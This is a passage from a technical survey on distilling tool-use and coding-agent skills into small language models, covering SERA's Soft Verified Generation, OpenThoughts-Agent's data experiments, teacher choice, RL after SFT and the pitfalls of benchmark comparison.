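DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use a search engine or even a calculator. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same base model, R1 doubled the AIME score from 39.2% to 79.8% but raised the SWE-bench Verified score only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to software tasks taking too long to score for large-scale RL. Nearly all of the distillation data consisted of single exchanges, so it gave the distilled models almost no examples of how to handle new information that arrives partway through a task.

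An agent depends on such information. Luo and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to make a program work with a new version of a library. It replaces an outdated function everywhere, and the test for that function passes, but the full test suite shows that the change broke something else. The agent undoes the change and writes a narrower fix. It could not have reliably predicted that failure by reasoning longer before the first edit, and the student needs to learn how to react to it.

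*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) directly compared training on written reasoning with training on tool-use trajectories. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 math problems, the teacher produced either a written step-by-step solution or a trajectory in which it ran Python code and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The team dropped wrong attempts and, as is usual for trajectories, left the tool results out of the loss. They tested the students on four factual and four math benchmarks, with at most five steps per question.

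They also tried two additions. The teacher did worse on ordinary math problems as an agent than when it wrote out a solution, apparently because it started calculating too soon. They therefore had it begin each trajectory with the first step of a written solution. At test time, they had the student draft each action eight times, discarded code that crashed, and used the most common result. The scores, from May 2025, are averages over the eight benchmarks.

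| Student | Reasoning only | Reasoning with retrieved documents | Tool use | Tool use with both additions | Tools without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 1.5B | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 7.9 |
| 3B | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 21.2 |
| 7B | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 36.5 |

Students that learned to use tools did better than reasoning-only students at every size, and roughly matched those two to three times as large. This holds for the 1.5B and 3B students even without the additions. Providing documents at the start did not achieve the same result, because a student that can search can look up a second fact after reading the first.

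The last column shows how much of this is due to distillation. Before distillation, the 7B model could already use the tools fairly well, and it scored higher with them than it did after training on written reasoning. Distillation added only about 3 points. The 1.5B model could hardly use the tools beforehand and gained 20 points.

On MATH-500, the 7B student did worse with tools, scoring 67.8% with tools and both additions compared with 72.6% with reasoning only. Kang and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 had already been trained heavily on written solutions to such problems, and that some problems need algebraic insight that code does little to supply. They also acknowledge that their method does not directly improve a student's underlying reasoning. Because their teacher wrote short solutions, the study does not compare tool use with R1-style traces.

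Five steps of searching and calculating are also very different from repairing a large program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a student's early mistakes after SFT cause problems that compound over longer tasks.

### Small reasoning models in late 2026

Small models have since overtaken R1 in contest mathematics. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that Loopie-20B-A2B, which has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token, scored 92.1% on AIME 2024 and 83.8% on AIME 2025 in July. Some of the improvement on AIME 2024 may have occurred because its problems have been online longer.

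Developers now train reasoning and tool use together. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. Its SFT data starts out as 83% science and math reasoning and 6% agent trajectories, but by the last stage 69% is trajectories. The trajectories come from several harnesses so that the model doesn't depend on one. The team excludes mistaken steps from the loss but leaves them in the context, which trains the model to recover from errors without training it to make them. The lab reports that the model, released in July, beats Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on a range of agent benchmarks.

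The best-documented small model is from Meta. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and reported its results in November. It scored 59.4% on AIME 2024, higher than DeepSeek's 7B student, and 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 15.3 points above the next best model of up to 7.3 billion parameters that they tested. They attribute much of this to pretraining. In their experiments, later training sharpened abilities the base model already had but did not reliably add missing ones. The Berkeley group reached a similar conclusion about chatbots in 2023.

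## SERA, a coding agent trained for about $2,000

In January 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released a family of small coding agents trained only with SFT. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026) reports that beating every earlier agent with public code, data and weights costs about $2,000, or 40 days on a single GPU. The team had five members and started with 32 GPUs.

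One of them, Tim Dettmers, had tried an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench in 2024. It solved almost nothing, largely because it misspelled function names when looking them up. Dettmers (2026) recounts that he changed the harness to find the nearest real name, which raised the score to 7%. Repairing unfinished tool calls raised it to 14%, and further fixes to 24%. Newer open-weight models made fewer of these mistakes, and the problem became a shortage of trajectories to train them on.

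### Making tasks without tests

The usual way to make such trajectories depends on tests. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) put bugs into 128 working Python projects and kept the ones that made a test fail, which gave them 50,000 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks. Only the successful attempts, 36% of the total, could go into the training data. The method works well, but every project needs a good test suite and an environment to run it in.

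Ai2's team could not afford that. They began by inserting bugs without testing them and told the teacher only that there was a bug somewhere downstream of a certain function. The teacher often tidied the code instead of fixing the bug. This looked like a fault until Saurabh Shah, who had worked on RL, told the others that training on incorrect data often gives good results. The team then stopped inserting bugs altogether.

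The resulting method, Soft Verified Generation, has four steps:

1. Choose a random function in a working codebase and one of 51 types of bug. Tell the teacher that a bug of this type lies downstream of the function. Usually there is none, but the teacher explores the code and finds something to change, such as a missing edge case or inaccurate documentation. This gives a first trajectory, T₁, and a first patch, P₁ (the lines it added and removed).
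2. Have the teacher turn T₁ into a pull request, the note in which a programmer describes a proposed change. It also gets a real example from SWE-bench Verified to show the format.
3. Give the teacher the original code again, with only the pull request, and ask it to make the change. This gives T₂ and P₂.
4. Compare the two patches line by line.

The comparison uses recall, the share of the first patch's lines that the second patch reproduces:

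r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

Suppose P₁ changes ten lines, and P₂ contains seven of them along with five others. Then r = 7/10 = 0.7, and the trajectory passes if the threshold is 0.5. The five extra lines don't lower r, because the formula divides only by the size of P₁. If P₂ had made the same improvement with entirely different lines, r would be 0.

Shen and colleagues call a trajectory "hard-verified" when r = 1, "soft-verified" when r lies between 0 and 1, and "unverified" when r = 0. Even "hard-verified" means only that the teacher made the same change twice, and nobody has checked whether the change was good.

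Because the method doesn't need tests or real bugs, a codebase of 1,000 functions can supply 51,000 different starting prompts. The team generated more than 200,000 trajectories from 121 codebases and published them all.

### The models and their scores

The main student was Qwen 3-32B. Its two teachers were GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters, and GLM-4.6, with 357 billion, both open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Shen and colleagues preferred them to closed models because they were cheap, showed their full reasoning and would not change during an experiment. Because the weights were open, no provider could have stopped the project by restricting an API.

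The table gives SWE-bench Verified scores at two context lengths. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and 32K means about 32,000 tokens. An agent that opens many files can reach that limit before it has fixed anything.

| Model | How it was made | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | The student before training | 24.4% | |
| SWE-smith | SFT on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories | 32.6% | |
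| SkyRL-Agent | RL | 39.4% | |
| DeepSWE | RL | 42.2% | |
| SERA-32B-GA | SFT, GLM-4.5-Air as teacher | 46.6% | 51.7% |
| SERA-32B | SFT, GLM-4.6 as teacher | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| *Devstral Small 2* | Mistral's 24B open-weight model | 50.0% | 59.1% |
| *GLM-4.5-Air* | Teacher | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| *GLM-4.6* | Teacher | 60.8% | |

At 32K tokens of context, SERA-32B and Devstral Small 2 perform about equally, since their scores differ by no more than the point or two that either model varies between runs. At 64K, SERA-32B is about five points behind, probably in large part because it was never trained on sequences longer than 32K tokens. Dettmers says that a model of this size "will not give you frontier performance right now".

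### What the money bought

Shen and colleagues based their cost claims on a series of student models, each trained on more GLM-4.5-Air trajectories than the last. They trained each model three times and averaged the scores. The costs include generating the data and training on it, at $2 per hour for an H100 GPU.

| Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified, 32K | Cost with teacher on own GPUs | Cost with teacher through Z.ai's API |
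|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5% | $75 | $37 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | $280 | $138 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | $560 | $275 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | $1,382 | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $2,987 | $1,469 |

They fitted a curve through these results:

y = c − a·x^(−b)

Here y is the score, x is the cost in thousands of dollars, c is the ceiling the curve approaches, and a and b determine how fast it does so. The comparison between SERA and a rival divides the rival's cost by the cost at which the curve reaches the rival's score.

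The RL comparison was with SkyRL. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, used 4,601 GPU-hours to raise the same Qwen model to 39.4%, which comes to $9,202 at $2 an hour. A cost ratio of 26 implies that SERA reaches 39.4% for about $350, which fits the table. The ratio overstates SFT's cost advantage in one way, since SkyRL had no teacher and SERA's cost excludes developing its teacher.

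The estimate that SERA is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith is less reliable. Shen and colleagues compared SWE-smith's cost of $3,395 with the $60 SERA needed to reach the same score, 32.6%. That score came from their own training run on SWE-smith's data. Yang and colleagues had reported 40.2% for their SWE-smith model, and Cao and colleagues measured it at 38% with a simple harness and a 40K context. SERA needed about $280 to pass 38%, which makes it roughly 12 times cheaper by that standard.

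Much of the saving also comes from the choice of teacher. Generating 16,000 trajectories costs about $3,000 with GLM-4.5-Air on rented GPUs and $8,400 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet through its API. A developer who used Claude as the teacher would lose most of the price advantage per trajectory but still wouldn't need to build test environments.

Ai2 gives the $2,000 figure for SERA-32B, its best model, but it doesn't quite match the training data. The model learned from 25,224 GLM-4.6 trajectories, which would cost about $4,300 at the paper's rate of 17 cents each. Based on the table, $2,000 buys a score of around 45% to 47%. That still beats any earlier fully open agent of this size, so the discrepancy matters less than it might seem.

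The estimated cost of matching Devstral Small 2 is much less certain. The paper's introduction gives $9,000, its appendices give $6,000 to $47,000 depending on the teacher and how it is hosted, and Ai2's public announcement, *Open Coding Agents* (2026), gives $12,000. All of these estimates extrapolate the curve well past the last measured point, where it is nearly flat. More than doubling the data, from 7,400 trajectories to 16,000, added only 2.6 points. The fitted ceiling is about 70%, which is hard to believe for a student whose teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, scores 50.5%.

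### Why weak checking was enough

Shen and colleagues trained students on sets of up to 7,400 trajectories with different recall thresholds, including a set with r = 0. The students' scores stayed within 2.9 points of one another, and stricter checking brought no steady gain. Students trained on trajectories from the first attempt, which have nothing to be checked against, did equally well.

None of these sets had passed any tests, so the comparison with tested data has to come from other experiments. With the same student, the same teacher (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 4,776 trajectories each, training on SERA's data gave 30.0% and training on SWE-smith's tested data gave 25.3%. Against a tested mixture from another project, BugPilot, SERA scored 48.5% to BugPilot's 49.9%, with about 9% fewer examples. In both comparisons, SERA's data included only trajectories with r = 1. The evidence for trajectories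 with r = 0 is therefore indirect: they did about as well as those with r = 1, which did about as well as tested ones.

This is likely because many of the steps are still good, as they are in long math traces that end in a wrong answer. An agent may spend thirty steps searching for a function and reading the code around it before it makes an edit, and a student that starts out bad at searching can learn a great deal from those steps even if the edit is wrong. Dettmers has some evidence that searching matters this much. In an earlier experiment, the team gave various models a summary of a function and asked them to find it in the codebase. A model's performance on this task predicted its SWE-bench score almost perfectly.

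Low recall is also weak evidence that a patch is bad. The starting code had no known bug, so P₁ is one of many possible improvements, and a different P₂ may be just as good. Some of the "unverified" data is therefore probably fine.

Shen and colleagues expect this to change once a student has learned to navigate a codebase and turn a request into an edit. They suggest that after that, the student may learn only from correct code, but they could not test this at their scale. Their statistical test found no significant difference between thresholds, but the result was fairly close to significance (p = 0.066). With only three runs per threshold, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from checking.

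Some evidence from terminal work suggests that checking matters. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compares two ways of selecting trajectories to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one, GPT-5.1 read each attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. In the other, a program checked the result. Models trained on program-checked attempts did better at every training-set size from 1,000 to 8,000 examples. This doesn't directly contradict SERA, since both sets were checked in some way and a terminal task often has a single required end state. But it is a reason not to assume that checking is useless for agents in general.

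The student needed the teacher's reasoning. When the team stripped the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and left only the tool calls, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below that of the untrained Qwen model. Part of the drop may have come from training a model that normally reasons before it acts to stop reasoning. GLM-4.5-Air was a better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by more than eight points, although the two score about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues suspect this is because GLM's reasoning traces were longer and more elaborate.

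### Specialising in one codebase

Ai2 cares most about using coding agents on companies' private code. General models have not been trained on this code, and many companies do not want to send it to a provider. Soft Verified Generation can produce thousands of training examples from one codebase, even one without tests.

Private code has no benchmark, so the team used three public projects: Django (a framework for building websites), SymPy (symbolic mathematics) and Sphinx (documentation). Together, these supply 350 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The team trained a separate Qwen 3-32B on 8,000 trajectories from each project, at a cost of about $1,300. The table gives each model's score on tasks from its own project only.

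| Project | Tasks | Specialised student, 32K | GLM-4.5-Air, 32K | Specialised student, 64K | GLM-4.5-Air, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| SymPy | 75 | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

At 32K, the student matched a teacher more than three times its size on Django and SymPy. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the student having the project's details in its weights, while the teacher has to read them afresh each time. Specialisation helped on Django, where training on 10,000 general trajectories gave only 45.6%. On SymPy, the general data already matched the teacher's 48.9%.

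The evidence supports at most a match between student and teacher, although Ai2 also speaks of surpassing the teacher. The lead on Django is about two tasks out of 231, and Shen and colleagues list the match among their low-confidence results. The result also depends on a filter that dropped first attempts with patches of more than 40 lines. Without it, the Django student scored 49.9%. The team tried several filters for each project and reported the one that did best on the same benchmark tasks, which tends to inflate the score.

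The dates of the training data are also a problem. The data came from five versions of each project, spread over the whole period that the benchmark covers, and later versions already contain the official fixes for earlier tasks. The student was not trained to reproduce the files it read, but the teacher may have quoted or imitated repaired code in what it wrote. Yang and colleagues avoided this in a smaller experiment on SymPy by training on a version from just before their test tasks began. Specialisation raised their model's score from 33.3% to 42.4%, but on only 22 tasks, so the gain was about two more tasks solved.

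It is still unclear whether these results carry over to private code, because Qwen had probably seen all three projects in pretraining. The model might improve more on a codebase it hasn't seen, or that codebase might be harder to learn.

### The teacher as an approximate ceiling

Shen and colleagues say that a student's performance is "largely bounded by the teacher's capability", and that when a student does surpass its teacher, the margin is modest. Their general models fit this pattern. SERA-32B-GA closed about 85% of the gap between Qwen 3-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. SERA-32B closed about 69% of the larger gap to GLM-4.6, about the same proportion as NVIDIA's largest terminal student.

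A stronger teacher helped only with enough data and a large enough student. With few trajectories, students of GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6 did equally well, and GLM-4.6's students did better only when GLM-4.5-Air's began to level off. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 31.7% with either teacher. A developer with a small budget therefore loses little by using the cheaper teacher.

SERA is a cheap way to train a coding agent on the outputs of a stronger model that someone else has already built. At the frontier there is no stronger model to learn from, and Shen and colleagues accept that further progress there may need RL.

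### Why coding agents are hard to compare

The paper may be most useful for its account of what distorts claims about small agents. Context length is the largest factor. Devstral Small 2 scores 50.0% at 32K, 59.1% at 64K and 68.0% at 256K, so a rival could appear to beat it by 10 points by running with more context. Some harnesses also delete old tool results to save space, which lets a model work longer within the same nominal limit.

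Chance also affects the scores. Across 78 experimental conditions with three runs each, the standard deviation was typically 1.2 points and sometimes as high as 3. Many published improvements are only 1 to 3 points and come from a single run. In one of Ai2's experiments, one setting scored higher in two runs and another scored higher in the third.

Training data can also help one model but not another. SWE-smith's data raised Qwen 2.5-32B to 32.6%, but Qwen 3-32B reached only about 25%, barely above its starting score. The way a developer shortens long trajectories also affects the score. Choosing trajectories that almost fit into 32K tokens gave 43.0%, compared with 37.5% for cutting a random selection of long ones.

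SERA was trained in a harness called SWE-agent, and it can get stuck in loops when another harness formats tool results slightly differently. Ai2 wrote a program that translates between SERA and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but the model still tries to call a "submit" tool that doesn't exist there. Shen and colleagues tested SERA only on SWE-bench Verified, so their results don't measure its ability at other kinds of work.

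With those cautions, SERA's lead did not last long. In February, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reported 64.0% for a distilled agent built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. By October, *ReTerm* (2026) had reported 58.4% for a 9-billion-parameter agent. Its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 45.2% before that training, well above the 31.7% that SERA's 8-billion-parameter version scored after its own training.

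## OpenThoughts-Agent and the test of general agent skill

The OpenThoughts-Agent project examined whether distilled agents such as SERA can do well beyond the one benchmark their makers targeted. The project is a collaboration of universities and institutes, including Stanford and Berkeley, and follows the OpenThoughts work on reasoning data. In June 2026 it published more than 100 controlled experiments on training data for agents, along with its best student model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B.

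Distilled reasoning models failed almost completely. On the project's seven agent benchmarks, DeepSeek's 7B student averaged 0.5% and OpenThinker3-7B averaged 0.6%.

### Six choices, tested one at a time

The team divided the making of a training set into six steps:

1. Find a source of tasks.
2. Decide how many sources to mix.
3. Rewrite the task instructions, or leave them alone.
4. Select which tasks to keep.
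5. Choose a teacher to attempt them.
6. Filter the resulting trajectories.

For each option at each step, OpenThoughts-Agent produced 10,000 trajectories, trained Qwen3-8B on them with SFT, and tested the student three times on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 terminal tasks at four difficulty levels.

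Scores on the SWE-bench tasks vary much more than scores on Terminal-Bench, so a plain average would mostly reflect SWE-bench. The team therefore ranked the options by an average of normalised scores:

z = (score − mean score of all options) / standard deviation

The three runs repeat the test but not the training, so the error margins don't include variation between training runs. Two of the experiments use SWE-smith's tasks with what seems to be the same recipe, and the student's average differs by about two points between them.

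### Which tasks to use

The source of the training tasks affected the student's scores most. OpenThoughts-Agent compared 95 sources, including bug collections, puzzles and web forums. Depending on the source, the student scored between 0% and 32.3% on the SWE-bench tasks, and between 0.4% and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench.

Few task sources gave good results on both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. SWE-smith's artificial bugs gave the best SWE-bench score but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. Questions from Super User, a forum about computer problems, gave the best Terminal-Bench score but only 13.3% on SWE-bench. A forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos ranked third overall with just 997 distinct tasks.

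This favors mixing sources, but only up to a point. With the total fixed at 10,000 trajectories, SWE-smith alone gave an average of 16.7%, the best four sources gave 18.2%, and the best 32 gave 15.0%. The final recipe uses SWE-smith, Super User, Tezos and a collection of synthetic GitHub issues.

Rewriting the instructions did not help. Choosing the tasks that got the longest responses from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, raised the score by about 3 points. Long responses probably indicate hard tasks, and Guha and colleagues had also found response length useful for reasoning data.

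At the last step, the best filter dropped every trajectory with fewer than five turns. Longer trajectories also contain more text, so the team repeated the comparison with about 145 million tokens in each set. Training on the filtered set still gave higher scores than training on a random selection, with 24.7% versus 19.3% on SWE-bench and 10.9% versus 7.1% on Terminal-Bench.

### The strongest model was the worst teacher

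OpenThoughts (2025) had already reported in its launch post that switching between GPT models as teachers made no difference to the student, while switching to GLM-4.6 nearly doubled its score. The June study compared five teachers on the same task sources, and the table shows each student's score beside its teacher's. The teacher score for GLM-4.6 comes from Pi and colleagues, and the GLM-4.7 score is for a less compressed copy than the one used as the teacher.

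| Teacher | Teacher's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Student: SWE-bench (100 tasks) | Student: TBLite | Student: Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 32.7% | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.1% | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.5% | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Highest of the five | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |

The team names GLM-4.7 as the best teacher based on the normalised ranking, but Kimi K2.5 has a slightly higher plain average, and the top three are too close to separate. The result for GPT-5.3-Codex is much firmer, because its student came last on all three benchmarks.

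The team did not run an experiment to find the cause. One possible cause is hidden reasoning, since OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning traces and SERA's student did far worse without its teacher's reasoning. But these 8B students used a chat format without separate reasoning. One trained on GLM-4.7's trajectories wrote only about 30 tokens of separate reasoning per attempt, compared with more than 4,000 tokens of other text. Such a student must have learned mostly from the analysis, plans and commands that the Terminus 2 harness requires every teacher to write out.

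Another possible explanation is that the teacher's style is unfamiliar to the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers from distant model families, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, often produced worse students, but that no simple rule based on size or family predicts a good match. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared 30 teachers and reached a similar conclusion even when every answer in the training data was correct, so a strong teacher's mistakes can't be the main problem.

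The closest test for agents is *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), which took 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher on a common set of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest of the teachers at solving tasks but produced the best students at both sizes tested. Error recovery did not explain this, since DeepSeek's students stayed ahead after every trajectory with an explicit error message was removed. Length did not explain it either, since DeepSeek's longest successful trajectories produced worse students than its shortest. The study favours an explanation it calls "environment-grounded supervision", which apparently refers to how closely the teacher's text follows what the terminal shows.

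The result on length and the five-turn rule can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Dropping very short trajectories removes tasks that are too easy for a model to learn much from. When a task has both a short and a long solution, the extra steps in the long one may simply not help solve it.

A teacher may also reason for too long. In experiments with web-browsing agents, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found that a smaller reasoning budget raised the teacher's own success rate in all six test environments. The paper suggests that concise reasoning is easier for a student to learn from, or that long deliberation leads the teacher into errors.

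Strong models can still be the better teachers when the student doesn't have to imitate their text. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) gives a small agent memories extracted from a teacher's successful attempts. With an 8B student, the better a teacher did on the tasks, the better its student did. GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the tasks and its student 58.9%, while Qwen3-32B solved 34.4% and its student 39.3%. This pattern didn't hold with a 4B student, for which GPT-5-mini was a better teacher than the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro.

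The four better teachers in the OpenThoughts comparison are all open-weight models, so a developer following this recipe would have gained nothing from access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Seven benchmarks

The final model is Qwen3-32B trained on 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7. Training took about five hours on 96 GPUs, which would cost roughly $1,000 at the hourly rate Ai2 used for SERA, excluding the cost of generating the data.

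The team tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and five benchmarks they had not used to design the recipe. Aider Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages, and BFCL-Parity measures whether a model calls functions correctly. In MedAgentBench, the agent works with a simulated hospital's patient records. GAIA-127 has multi-step questions for a general assistant, run here without a search service, and FinanceAgent-Terminal has 50 questions about company filings. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-32B*, the model's public description, reports an average of 44.8% across all seven benchmarks.

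| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B, untrained | SERA-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B | GLM-4.7 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 49.4% | 41.9% | 54.0% | 63.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 9.7% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 32.7% |
| *Held out:* | | | | | |
| Aider Polyglot | 28.9% | 26.7% | 24.9% | 32.4% | 46.5% |
| BFCL-Parity | 68.3% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
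| MedAgentBench | 6.8% | 15.6% | 62.6% | 47.8% | 55.4% |
| GAIA-127 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 22.3% | 23.6% | 45.4% |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | 9.3% | 17.3% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 60.0% |
| **Average of seven** | 22.8% | 28.1% | 40.9% | 44.8% | 55.7% |

The student closed about two-thirds of the gap between its base model and its teacher, a share similar to those of SERA-32B and NVIDIA's largest student on single benchmarks. The scores are not directly comparable to public leaderboards because the team gave 32B models up to 16 times the usual time limit, capped at two hours.

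### How far the skill transfers

On the five held-out benchmarks, OpenThinkerAgent-32B averaged 46.7%, compared with 24.6% for the base model before fine-tuning. SERA-32B averaged 27.5%, so almost nothing it learned from 25,000 trajectories of Python repair carried over. OpenSWE-32B, another specialist, solved none of the GAIA or finance tasks, although its developers report 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a score the OpenThoughts team could not reproduce.

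Qwen3-32B rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on MedAgentBench without any medical training data, but part of that gain is less impressive than it looks. The older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 37.4% with no agent distillation. The untrained Qwen3 probably scored so low because it struggled with the harness, and SFT fixed that. On Aider Polyglot, where the base model already did fairly well, the same training added only 3.5 points, and the other two students fell below the base.

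The team also ran OpenThinkerAgent-32B on every benchmark in Terminus 2, the harness its training data came from, so even the new, held-out tasks had a familiar setup. It remains unclear how the model would perform with different tools. The team tested each rival model in both Terminus 2 and its developer's preferred harness, and kept the better score.

OpenThinkerAgent's lead over Nemotron-Terminal-32B is narrower than it looks from the averages. Their scores on Terminal-Bench, GAIA and the finance tasks are within the margin of error. Nemotron leads by almost 15 points on MedAgentBench, and it scores 48.6% to OpenThinkerAgent's 41.3% on TBLite, which the team left out of the average. OpenThinkerAgent's overall lead on the held-out benchmarks comes entirely from BFCL-Parity.

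### Nemotron-Terminal's breadth

Pi and colleagues at NVIDIA designed their data for Terminal-Bench alone, yet their model transfers surprisingly well, possibly because the tasks are so varied. Over half of the training examples come from the new terminal tasks, in which the agent must install packages, read input files and write results to a specified location. For many of these tasks, the teacher model generated a scenario that combined three to five basic skills, such as parsing a file and searching a graph, in one of nine areas that include security and data processing. The team prepared one container for each area so that they didn't have to build and check one for every task.

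The new tasks contributed most to the 8B student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The student scored 9.7% when trained only on the adapted math and programming problems, but training on the new tasks alone brought it within a point of its score with the full training set.

Pi and colleagues also break down the 32B student's gains by type of task. Its score rose from 5.0% to 31.7% on the 24 software engineering tasks and from 5% to 50% on the four data-processing tasks. It still solved none of the four mathematics tasks, although a third of its training examples were math problems, and it solved none of the seven scientific computing tasks. Most categories have so few tasks that the exact figures mean little, but the gains are clearly concentrated in routine computer work. Searching patient records and company filings is fairly similar work, which would fit the model's results on those benchmarks.

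### More trajectories

OpenThoughts also released students trained on smaller samples. It reports their scores in *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-316*, *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-1K* and *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-10K*. The hosting company Featherless gives one more set in *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-3.16K*.

| Trajectories | SWE-bench (100 tasks) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 13.7% | 7.5% |
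| 316 | 16.3% | 24.2% | 13.1% |
| 1,000 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 10.9% |
| 3,160 | 30.3% | 24.7% | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 16.9% |
| 31,600 | 48.0% | | 21.2% |
| 100,000 | 55.7% | 41.3% | 26.2% |

The last tenfold increase added 20.7 points on SWE-bench and 9.3 on Terminal-Bench, with no sign of levelling off.

Training on small samples appears to harm the model on SWE-bench, but this may come from how the team measured the base. The model descriptions list Terminus 2 as the harness for every score, whereas the full results mark the base's 7.5% on Terminal-Bench as an OpenHands score. OpenThoughts' earlier model description, *OpenThinker-Agent-v1*, reports that Qwen3-32B scored 5.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9% on Terminal-Bench in Terminus 2. If the base's 26.7% on SWE-bench also comes from a harness that produces higher scores, training on even 316 trajectories may have helped.

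Extra attempts at the same tasks stopped improving the student after 31,600 trajectories. Adding sources did not help either, since eight did about as well as four and sixteen did worse. Rewriting the Tezos questions into more than 21,000 versions did help, although they contained no new underlying problems. Rewriting had not helped with 10,000 trajectories, when the student had not yet seen the same wording so often.

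### Adding reinforcement learning

The team tried RL only on 8B students. A model learns almost nothing from RL if it hardly ever passes the tests. Qwen3-8B gained little from RL alone and reached 1.9% on Terminal-Bench, so the team trained it on 10,000 of GLM-4.7's attempts at SWE-smith tasks before applying RL. According to OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-8B-ColdStartSFTForRL*, this stage gives the model the interaction format and tool-use behaviour that make RL stable.

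| 8B model | SWE-bench (100 tasks) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| RL only | 1.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| SFT on 10,000 trajectories | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| The same SFT, then RL | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% |

Across the seven benchmarks, the model trained with SFT and then RL averaged 27.9%, while an 8B student trained with SFT on 100,000 trajectories averaged 27.4%. RL thus made up for 90,000 of the teacher's trajectories, which matters to developers with limited access to a teacher, but it took 46 hours on 24 GPUs. The Terminal-Bench score is also the best of three nearly identical RL runs, and the others scored 8.6% and 12.4%.

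The best tasks for RL were short programming puzzles from a source that had ranked 85th of 95 for SFT. A puzzle that takes one function gives an SFT student little worth copying, but the puzzles suited RL because they had reliable automatic tests and were hard enough that the model passed only some of the time. After RL on them, the model made about 41 tool calls per attempt instead of 31 and corrected itself more often. Of the 100 SWE-bench tasks, it solved 18 that it had failed before RL and no longer solved one. Later in the same run, it began to deliberate until it ran out of time and its reward collapsed, so the team kept an earlier checkpoint.

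Other results suggest that whether a model needs SFT before RL depends on the setup. *SETA* (2026) reports that its best RL run raised Qwen3-8B from 3.6% to 12% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, although the OpenThoughts team measured a SETA model at only 1.5%. *Tmax* (2026), from Ai2 and the University of Washington, describes an RL recipe that brings a 9B model to 33%, well above the distilled 32B student. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) first trains Qwen3-8B on 78,000 converted OpenThoughts trajectories and then applies RL.

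### An older base model

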